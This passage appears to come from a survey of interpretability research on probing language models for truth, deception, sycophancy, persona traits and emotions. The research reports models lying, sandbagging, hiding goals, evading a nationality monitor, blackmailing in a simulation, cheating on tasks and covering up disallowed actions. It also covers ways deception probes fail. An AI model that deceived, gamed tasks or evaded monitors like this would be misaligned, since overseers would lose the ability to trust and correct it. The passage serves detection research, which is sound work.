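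The results of asking models to rate answers also count against dishonesty, because a model that picks out the true answer when asked is not concealing much. For the largest model, asking closed 29 points of the 40-point gap between standard scoring and the best reading of hidden states. For the 13-billion-parameter model, asking did about as well as reading. The gap between asking and reading was wide only for the smallest model, which may just have been bad at rating answers in words.

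Even the remaining gap need not mean that the model is withholding a belief. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, cite a 2023 study of disagreements between truth probes and model outputs, which found that the probes were often better calibrated where the output was uncertain. A probe can make better use of weak evidence than the model's last layers do. Zou and colleagues also found that reading hidden states beat prompting with the same examples on ordinary benchmarks of science, common sense and reading comprehension. Those questions aren't designed to elicit popular myths, so dishonesty seems an unlikely explanation for the gap on them.

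The TruthfulQA result is good evidence that hidden states contained information about correct answers that standard scoring missed. Showing dishonesty would require questions that a model answers correctly under neutral conditions but incorrectly when it has a reason to answer wrongly.

### The 2023 lie detector

Zou and colleagues computed a separate direction for honesty from the paired honest and dishonest instructions described earlier. It could tell which instruction the model had received in over 90% of held-out examples. To build a lie detector, they reversed the sign of the honesty score and added it up over the middle 20 layers, where readings were strongest:

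lie score at token t = − Σₗ hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ · v⁽ˡ⁾

In one demonstration, the model had to imagine being a student who had thrown away the teacher's gradebook to hide a D-minus. When the teacher asked everyone to report their own grade, the model said it would admit to the D-minus. The user then asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, and it said it would claim a B-plus. The detector responded more strongly to the second reply. The first reply was only narrowly honest, because the model gave "D" a probability of 39.8% and "C" 37.3% when it chose the letter.

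The detector also responded to mere talk of lying. In the honest reply, it flagged the words "say that I did better", although they came from a sentence explaining why one shouldn't. In the other reply, it flagged a remark about which grade would raise suspicion. It might also flag a model that is summarising a spy novel. Zou and colleagues left a full evaluation to later work, so they report no recall or false-alarm rate for these demonstrations.

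Steering gave some causal evidence that the honesty direction affects what the model says. Adding the direction made the model state the truth in every case tested, even when it was asked to lie. Subtracting it made an honest model claim that the world's highest mountain was in the United States. On TruthfulQA, adding a fixed direction raised standard accuracy only from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

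The larger gains, to 47.9% and 54.0%, required a new vector for each question. Zou and colleagues ran each question once with a request for a truthful answer and once with a request for an untruthful one, then added the difference between the hidden states. Such a vector can carry information about the particular question, so these gains are only weak evidence that a single direction represents honesty. Higher accuracy also doesn't show whether the model has become more honest or less inclined to repeat familiar phrases.

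### The search for a general truth direction

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had already trained small neural networks in 2023 to separate true from false statements using a model's hidden states. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that these classifiers did better than methods based on the model's output. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements.

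Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels by using a fact of logic, that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a question. They turned each question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". A probe p gave each text a probability of being true, and training minimised

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving both texts a probability of one half.

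Truth satisfies these conditions, but so does any other property that exactly one of the two answers has. Suppose every text mentions the user's opinion, and the probe gives 1 to the answer that matches it and 0 to the other. Both loss terms are then zero, whichever answer is true. This probe has the same loss as one that detects truth, so training may produce a probe for whichever property is easiest to find in the hidden states. Training also doesn't establish which end of the scale is "true", because swapping 1 and 0 leaves the loss at zero. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that the method still has problems generalising.

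Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used labelled statements and found a linear direction that separated true from false ones across topics and sentence structures. Poulis and colleagues point out that this work covered only factual statements and a few layers. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on similar sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on sentences with "not", meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The probes may have been detecting whether the city and country match, as they do in true affirmative sentences and false negated ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

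Probes generalised poorly to harder statements at every depth tested. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, while a probe trained on five-city claims scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements also produced a truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question.

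Ying and colleagues trained probes on a wider range of truths in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but all the probes did little better than guessing on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, sycophancy, the model changed its answer to a science question after a user who claimed to have a doctorate preferred another option. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement disobeyed the prompt and counted as a lie. On this second dataset, a probe for literal truth should have scored near 0 and a probe for compliance near 1, so these probes apparently tracked neither cleanly.

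Chat training seems to partly explain why truth probes fail on sycophancy. In the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. A developer who applies a ready-made truth probe to a chatbot would therefore miss much of its sycophancy.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that general truth directions exist alongside specialised ones. But a single vector can combine several specialised detectors. If one coordinate separates true from false facts and another separates candid from sycophantic answers, their sum works on both datasets even if the model never combines them. This explanation fits the steering results in the 8-billion-parameter model, where most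 specialised directions slightly increased the preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. As of 2026, broad training can produce a direction that works for many kinds of truth, but there is little evidence that models rely on one.

### Deception probes at a fixed false-alarm rate

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shifted the focus from statements to a model's own behaviour. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt their probe at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026). The probe is trained on factual statements that follow a system prompt encouraging honesty or deception. To monitor a reply, it scores each token and averages the scores. The threshold is meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

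Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on models that had an incentive to deceive. In one scenario, a model acting as a trading bot receives a tip, trades on it against company policy, and must then explain the trade to its boss. Other scenarios involved role-play and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The team reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying a discrepancy in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the averages for whole replies. Correcting the threshold reduced recall on the role-play data to 73.2%. At the earlier base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 7% of the probe's alarms would be right.

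Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues introduced later in 2025, tests detectors on lies that differ in subject and motive. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested seven kinds of probe on four of its settings, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs at about two-thirds of the model's depth. The last column gives results for a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

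| Setting | The lie | Logistic regression | Trained on the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | A fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The model picks a wrong answer when the right one might help someone cause harm | 0.31 | 0.82 |
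| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is worse than chance, because the probe consistently gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies. Perhaps the probe had learned to associate caution with honesty, and a denial of dangerous knowledge sounds cautious. More complex probes didn't fix this. The high figures in the last column show that the hidden states differ between honest and deceptive replies within each setting, though the difference could be a quirk of the dataset. Recall alone would have been misleading, because logistic regression flagged 76% of the lies on Harm-Pressure Choice at its default threshold, even though it tended to score honest replies higher.

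*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* analyses 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompts that ask for deception in the training data. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but this choice used the test results, so the figure is an upper bound.

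Lies that a model learns in training are harder to detect than lies it is prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a flaw, from two Qwen models. Some invented citations on AI safety, for example, and others did badly on maths questions in English, and all denied it when asked. The rebuilt probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from the threshold. The accuracy of a probe trained on answers to the follow-up question "did you lie?" also fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65.

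Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on the same types of trained liar. The team looked for knowing falsehoods (statements the model believes to be false) and gave up on detecting intent. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, about three-quarters of which add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. Their most complex probe reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. At test time, they insert "Yes." and then "No." as the model's answer to such a question and take the difference between the two scores.

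One study tested whether a probe could tell a model's false denial of its own hidden goal from its honest denial of a goal it didn't have. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of eight model organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that kept the user's gender secret, and 0.63 for one that underperformed at maths. A simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying the lie, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. Both methods depend on asking the model a direct question, and most of the benefit may come from that.

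For AI agents, which act through software tools, a detector can have a high AUROC but poor recall at low false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsified work, but recall of 56.8% at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. These rates apply to single turns. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent that took 20 turns would set off at least one alarm 18% of the time at the 1% rate.

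The agents were Gemini models, but the hidden states came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. The probe could therefore at best detect how GLM represented the behaviour in the transcripts, not what Gemini intended.

### Why verified deception is hard to find

All these figures depend on correct labels for the test replies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need for strategic deception, because whether a reply qualifies depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

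A model may produce a deceptive result out of habit. In one experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second model that made the decision. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording for some applicants. To find out, researchers would have to change the information the model has about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

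Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false statement is deceptive. In an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice before assuring the President that everything was secure. When asked who would write prompts like MASK's, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The assurance is false within the story, but the model may not be trying to deceive anyone outside it.

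A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. If the first prompt changed what Gemini believed, then calling itself Qwen was an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues modelled this experiment on the Convincing Game, the Liars' Bench setting where transferred probes did best.

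Researchers who look for knowing falsehoods don't have to show that the model intended to deceive, but they still have to show that it believed its statement was false. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence for this: the conversation clearly states the fact, the model gives the opposite answer when nothing pushes it to lie, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. The second kind assumes that the model's belief stays the same under pressure to lie, which the Qwen example calls into question.

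Cooney and colleagues relied mainly on the model's written reasoning, keeping only lies where the reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. They also tested some beliefs indirectly. For example, one model had learned to treat its user as a woman and to deny knowing this. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. Across such tests, the models based on Qwen 3.6 and trained to hide the user's gender showed the trained belief in 78% of cases.

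Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of verification is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method already detects. A language model that read the written reasoning of their model organisms reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far above the probes, partly because the researchers had selected lies that showed up in that reasoning. Their selection would have excluded a model that lied without writing down its reasons.

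Wrong labels can make a good lie detector score badly. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the labels for Llama-3.3-70B in the Harm-Pressure Choice data from Liars' Bench. The checking model disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If it was right every time, a perfect lie detector would appear to have 66% recall and a 13% false-alarm rate. Labels can also inflate a detector's score. If every example labelled "deceptive" is role-play, a detector of role-play will get a perfect score but may still miss a model that is deceiving its developers.

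A poor result can therefore mean that the detector failed or that the label was wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that their weak result on the maths model was a labelling problem, since the model may not have believed in that context that it underperformed. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They give a similar explanation for a model trained to promote a cloud provider to business customers but not to users of its free version. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. They suggest that the model in some sense has no hidden goal when it talks to free users. That may be correct, but an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have found nothing wrong.

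## Reading character traits, emotions and values

Zou and colleagues' immorality indicator responded to "use the gun" in harmless output, so it had probably detected a topic rather than anything about the model's character. A direction for power can mislead in the same way, because a model can explain how a coup works without seeking power.

A high score for a trait may reflect the topic of the text, a momentary state of the model or a lasting disposition. If a chatbot scores high for sycophancy, the conversation may be about flattery, the chatbot may be about to give in to this user, or it may tend to give in to users generally. A hidden state exists only while the model processes a text, so establishing a disposition requires consistent readings across many conversations.

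Suppose a chatbot's hidden states score an average of 1 along a sycophancy direction on neutral questions and 4 when users insist on a false belief. To test whether the topic causes the 3-point rise, a researcher could put the same insistent messages in a transcript and ask the chatbot to proofread it. If the score stays near 4, the direction mostly tracks what the text is about, but if it falls to 1, the score depends on the chatbot's own part in the conversation. Suppose a retrained version then scores 2.5 and 5.5 on the same texts. The extra 1.5 points can't come from the topic, so they are evidence of a changed disposition, as long as scores along unrelated directions haven't risen as much.

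### From a description to a persona vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The procedure starts from a plain-language description of the trait, and language models carry out most of the steps. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) applied the procedure to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for eight traits, including empathy, formality and sycophancy.

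For each trait, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts. One empathy prompt instructed the model to show compassion and genuine care, and its opposite instructed it to stick to facts and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. Claude also wrote 40 questions that could bring out the trait, such as how the model would support a friend who had just lost a job. Llama answered every question under every prompt, producing 400 replies per trait, and GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. To remove replies that didn't follow the instructions, the researchers kept replies to the positive prompts only if they scored above 50, and replies to the negative prompts only if they scored below 50.

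Each remaining reply is represented by its hidden state at one layer, averaged over the reply's tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' means. Like other directions derived from instructed behaviour, it can also reflect the effect of playing an assigned role, or the vocabulary of compassionate replies.

Karny and colleagues forecast how a chatbot will behave by projecting the hidden state at the last token of its system prompt onto the persona vector. They tested the forecast on 25 new prompts per trait, which asked for the trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variance in the score for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is harder because it is difficult to elicit consistently, and that refusals may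 have left fewer usable examples for safety-related traits.

These figures show that the score tracks what the prompt asks for, but the test didn't measure how strongly the trait appears in the answers. The same prompts were used to choose the layer, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Shorter prompts also produced more extreme scores than longer ones with equivalent content.

The team then asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits. Their predictions differed from the persona scores on 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but this assumes the scores are accurate. Errors in the scores could explain some of the disagreement, especially for hallucination.

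### Separating a trait from its wording

An empathy vector might respond mainly to words that kind people use. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tested for this problem with sparse-autoencoder features for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. For each trait, they used 500 pairs of short texts, each pair describing opposite reactions to the same situation. They looked for features of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B that were active much more often for one reaction than the other. Then they rewrote the pairs with different vocabulary and sentence structure.

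The table shows how many more of the 500 high-trait texts than low-trait texts activated the chosen feature.

| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 |
| Openness | 132 | 95 |

The features for agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion hardly depended on the wording. The neuroticism feature lost 45% of its gap, so particular words may explain much of its original success. Some shrinkage is expected anyway, because the researchers had selected features with large gaps on the original texts.

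Zhang and colleagues also used these features to steer the model in a separate set of situations in which a user asks for advice. Pushing a feature up or down moved the model's choices towards the high or low end of the trait, and the answers stayed coherent. A feature that affects choices in new situations represents more than a topic. But the experiment only shows how the model behaves under steering. To show that the model has a disposition, researchers would also have to find the feature unusually active across many situations without steering.

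### Traits that models show by default

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, looked for default traits by computing persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and strong steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if it starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is intractable if it starts below 70 and steering adds fewer than 10 points, or if the procedure can't produce a usable vector.

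All nine traits concerned with carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Of the 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen and three were natural. In gpt-oss, seven were steerable, seven were natural and four were intractable. The researchers couldn't extract a vector for the remaining trait, evil, because gpt-oss refused to write any positive examples for them to average. But a vector from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss worked in the original model. Failure to extract a persona vector is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent the trait.

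The label "natural" depends mostly on behaviour. A model that already scores 95 out of 100 for helpfulness can gain at most 5 points, so a small gain from steering doesn't show whether the vector is good. The scores also came from gpt-oss-20b, which was judging its own replies in half of the study. Zeng and colleagues compared its judgments with those of GPT-4.1-mini on three traits in a third model and found similar patterns. This gives some reassurance about the judging, but covers few of the traits.

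### Character before and after training

According to Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, persona vectors can also help developers monitor fine-tuning and filter out unsafe training data. One can measure a shift in character by running the model on the same prompts before and after training and computing

shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · v/|v|

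where v is the persona vector and each h̄ is an average hidden state over the prompts. Using the same prompts rules out topic as an explanation, as in the example of the retrained chatbot. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, cite Chen and colleagues' finding that training can push a model's character along such directions, often in unexpected ways.

A trait that appears across unrelated subjects is further evidence of a disposition. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "character" for a lasting disposition acquired in training and "persona" for its visible expression, which depends on the input. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on sycophantic, hallucinated or evil answers about one subject, such as health. The models then showed the same trait when asked about other subjects,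 such as careers and car maintenance, although the evil trait appeared more weakly than the other two. The new questions didn't ask for the trait, so neither the topic nor an instruction explains it.

Readings of training data are harder to interpret. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two kinds of training text, called "instructed-false" and "immersive-false", that implant the same seven false facts in a model. The researchers ran both through Qwen3.6-27B and scored them on eight trait directions, all of which had separated held-out examples perfectly. The instructed-false text scored significantly higher for sycophancy on all seven facts, but for dishonesty on only four and manipulativeness on three. For evil and callousness, the immersive-false text tended to score higher. The paper considers sycophancy the hardest trait to read as a clear sign of misalignment. The model had not yet trained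 on either text, so the scores describe the texts and at most predict what the model will learn from them.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. A model at that stage learns only to continue text and can't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so they described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, then asked what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, but still steered the finished chat model.

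Humour was an exception, since its vector had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining. For the other traits, the result suggests that chat training uses directions that already exist. These directions initially represent kinds of people who appear in text, so finding a direction for evil in a model doesn't show that the model is evil.

### Distance from the usual assistant

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model's overall character has moved from its usual assistant character. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. For each role, the models answered 240 questions under five system prompts. The researchers averaged the hidden states of the replies that a judge accepted as role-play to get a vector for each role.

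They then applied PCA to the role vectors. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants, reviewers and evaluators. The model's ordinary replies lay close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as

a = (average hidden state of ordinary replies) − (average of the role vectors)

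A lower score along the assistant axis means the model is less like its usual assistant character. To see when this happens, researchers had other language models play users in long conversations with the tested models. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

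This movement could reflect a change in the model or a change of subject. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the score of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the score depends mainly on the latest message and less on the model's earlier score. However, messages within a conversation resemble each other, so the latest one also indicates what kind of conversation it is. A better test would send the same message after an hour of coding and after an hour of emotional talk, so that any difference in score would come from the earlier conversation.

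Another experiment gives better evidence that the score describes more than the subject of the conversation. The model answered an ordinary question while playing a role, then received an unrelated harmful request. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer to that request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. The score accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers. It can't distinguish good roles from bad ones, since angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant end but demons gave more harmful answers.

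Lu and colleagues also intervened in Qwen and Llama to keep the score from falling below a typical value. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to elicit them, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The axis therefore seems to influence behaviour, at least when role-play elicits the harmful answers.

### Emotion concepts

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes their method and repeats it on Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, twelve for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, and was not allowed to name the emotion. The researchers averaged the hidden states of each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should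 be clear. The vector for emotion e is

vₑ = μₑ − μ

where μₑ is the average over the stories about that emotion and μ is the average over all 171 emotions. Because every emotion appears with every topic, the topics cancel out. The researchers also recorded hidden states on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions along which these varied, and removed those directions from every vector.

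The vectors form a pattern familiar from psychology, in which the first principal component tracks valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second tracks arousal (how activated the person is). In Claude, the correlations with human ratings of 45 emotions were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Hollowell found 0.72 and 0.67 in Gemma, but doesn't count arousal as replicated because it appeared only with the full set of emotions and in the later layers.

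Some of this pattern comes from vocabulary. When Hollowell used only Gemma's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, the correlation for valence was already 0.48. For arousal it was only 0.18, so the layers contribute much more to arousal.

The vectors responded to emotional passages in ordinary text, but often peaked at unexpected tokens. In Gemma, 52.6% of the vectors were most active at a number, punctuation mark, space or function word, compared with 66.0% of random directions. When a document that strongly activated a vector contained the name of its emotion, the peak fell on that word in only 9 of 148 cases. The peaks of the fear vectors overlapped so much that Hollowell likens these vectors to a single detector of racing hearts. A high average over a passage is therefore better evidence of emotional content than a high score at one token.

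As Peiris (2026) summarises in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, the emotion vectors in Claude respond to whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to a fictional character, the user or Claude itself. They do not track a lasting mood, so a high fear score in a ghost story may reflect only the story.

Steering showed that the vectors also affect what Claude does. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report a test in which Claude could blackmail someone in a simulated company. Steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

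Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion. They leave open whether Claude is conscious and don't claim that it feels anything. Their evidence couldn't show that it does, because a system that had learned only how desperate people act could produce the same vectors and steering results.

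The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross dispute even the weaker claim. They argue that human emotions have no consistent pattern in the brain, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of the concept than an emotion. They add that fear in people narrows attention and speeds up decisions, whereas Claude performs the same fixed computation whatever the vector's value. This second point is less convincing because, although the sequence of operations is fixed, the weight attention heads give to each earlier token depends on the hidden states. A fear vector could narrow attention in this sense, and researchers could measure whether it does.

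Peiris proposes that the vectors track situations instead. On this view, the "desperate" vector is active when an agent is running out of options, because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat more on tasks without sounding desperate, while steering away from "calm" made it cheat more and sound agitated. Peiris thinks real desperation should have shown in Claude's tone in the first case too, although people can act on desperation while sounding composed.

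A second example comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active while the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris takes this as a sign that the vectors track the situation of presenting finished work. But a person who believes a wrong proof is right would also be satisfied with it, so the example gives little reason to prefer either account.

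To distinguish between the two accounts, Peiris suggests reading emotion vectors in cases where Claude hid what it was doing and sparse-autoencoder features for concealment were active. If the emotion vectors' activation did not change, they would be missing something important about the model's behaviour. They might still represent emotions correctly in other cases, so the test would be better evidence of how useful they are for monitoring than of what they represent.

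### Whose preferences a direction tracks

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction, found by Gilg and colleagues, that separates tasks a model likes from tasks it dislikes. The direction tracks the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. When the model acts as its usual assistant, the score is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but phishing gets a high score when the model plays an evil character. A developer therefore can't assume that the direction shows values the model holds across characters.

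The score changes while the task stays the same, which is good evidence that it doesn't measure the topic. This is also evidence that the score doesn't measure fixed values of the model. Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probe behaved similarly when a conversation changed the character Gemma was playing. To learn a model's usual values, a researcher would have to take readings across many ordinary conversations and check that the model is playing its usual character, for example with the Assistant Axis.

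A model's preferences can't simply be read from its emotion vectors. Peiris reports that on tasks that Anthropic's models preferred, the readings correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, depending on the model, and with valence at −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the vectors were picking up engagement with a task rather than pleasure in it.

### Sycophancy under repeated pressure

Sycophancy often develops over several messages, as a user repeats a false claim and the model eventually gives in. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, tried to predict this from a summary of how the hidden states develop. Just as temperature summarises the motion of many molecules, their method reduces all the hidden states up to token t to a list of 128 numbers, zₜ. It trains an encoder f, which computes the summary,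 and a predictor T, which forecasts the next one, by minimising

|T(f(xₜ)) − f̄(xₜ₊₁)|

Here xₜ is the hidden states so far, the bars measure the total absolute difference, and f̄ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The copy helps prevent the trivial solution of making every summary identical. Because each summary has to predict the next one, it tends to keep what changes slowly and drop details of individual words. In a small test model, the summaries changed sharply at scene boundaries in a text that moved from a football match to a rainstorm and then to a library.

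A summary like this could easily track the topic, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained a version with sycophancy labels. They used about 14,000 examples in which a user either built a false claim into a question or argued against a position the model had to defend, and then kept pushing. Given the first 5–10% of a reply by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the labelled version was better than the other probes they tried at predicting whether the reply would be sycophantic. The version without labels did better than chance but worse than the labelled one, which suggests that sycophancy isn't among the main things the unlabelled summary tracks.

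The result shows that the outcome is partly predictable early in the reply. By then, the model may already have written "You're right", so a classifier given only the text might do as well. The comparison doesn't test this, because the competing methods also read hidden states. Predicting the outcome from the end of the user's message, before the reply begins, would avoid the problem.

A probe that works well on one kind of sycophancy may miss another. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy datasets formed two clusters in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Probes transferred very well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. Deception datasets did not divide as clearly. A low sycophancy score may therefore mean only that the model isn't showing the kind of sycophancy the probe was trained on.

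## Examining frontier models for reward hacking and test awareness

Most language models now write out some reasoning before they act, but this reasoning may not show why a model cheated or caused damage, even though it is the natural place for a developer to look first. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model represented that it was being tested but never wrote this down. Such cases are one reason developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, now read hidden states when they assess safety.

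### Two laboratories change their priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain completely how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team expects written reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

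If a model is good at solving problems silently, a harmless-looking transcript is weaker evidence that it isn't hiding anything, though the skill alone doesn't show that it is. Lindsey's other main reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigating these incidents often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted.

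Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models almost completely, because that still seemed far out of reach and partial understanding had already proved useful. The team also criticised how it had measured its own progress, having spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct hidden states better without knowing how good a reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose. It now wants each project to have a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress towards safety. A reader objected in the comments that such planning discourages important science, since Newton could hardly have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. That is a reasonable worry about basic research, but a safety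 assessment before a release has a definite question to answer and a deadline.

The number of transcripts is a further problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into outsiders' systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a fourth, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs such as public internet addresses flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This worked because internet access leaves recognisable text, whereas cheating on a task often leaves nothing so easy to search for.

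### Probes for reward hacking

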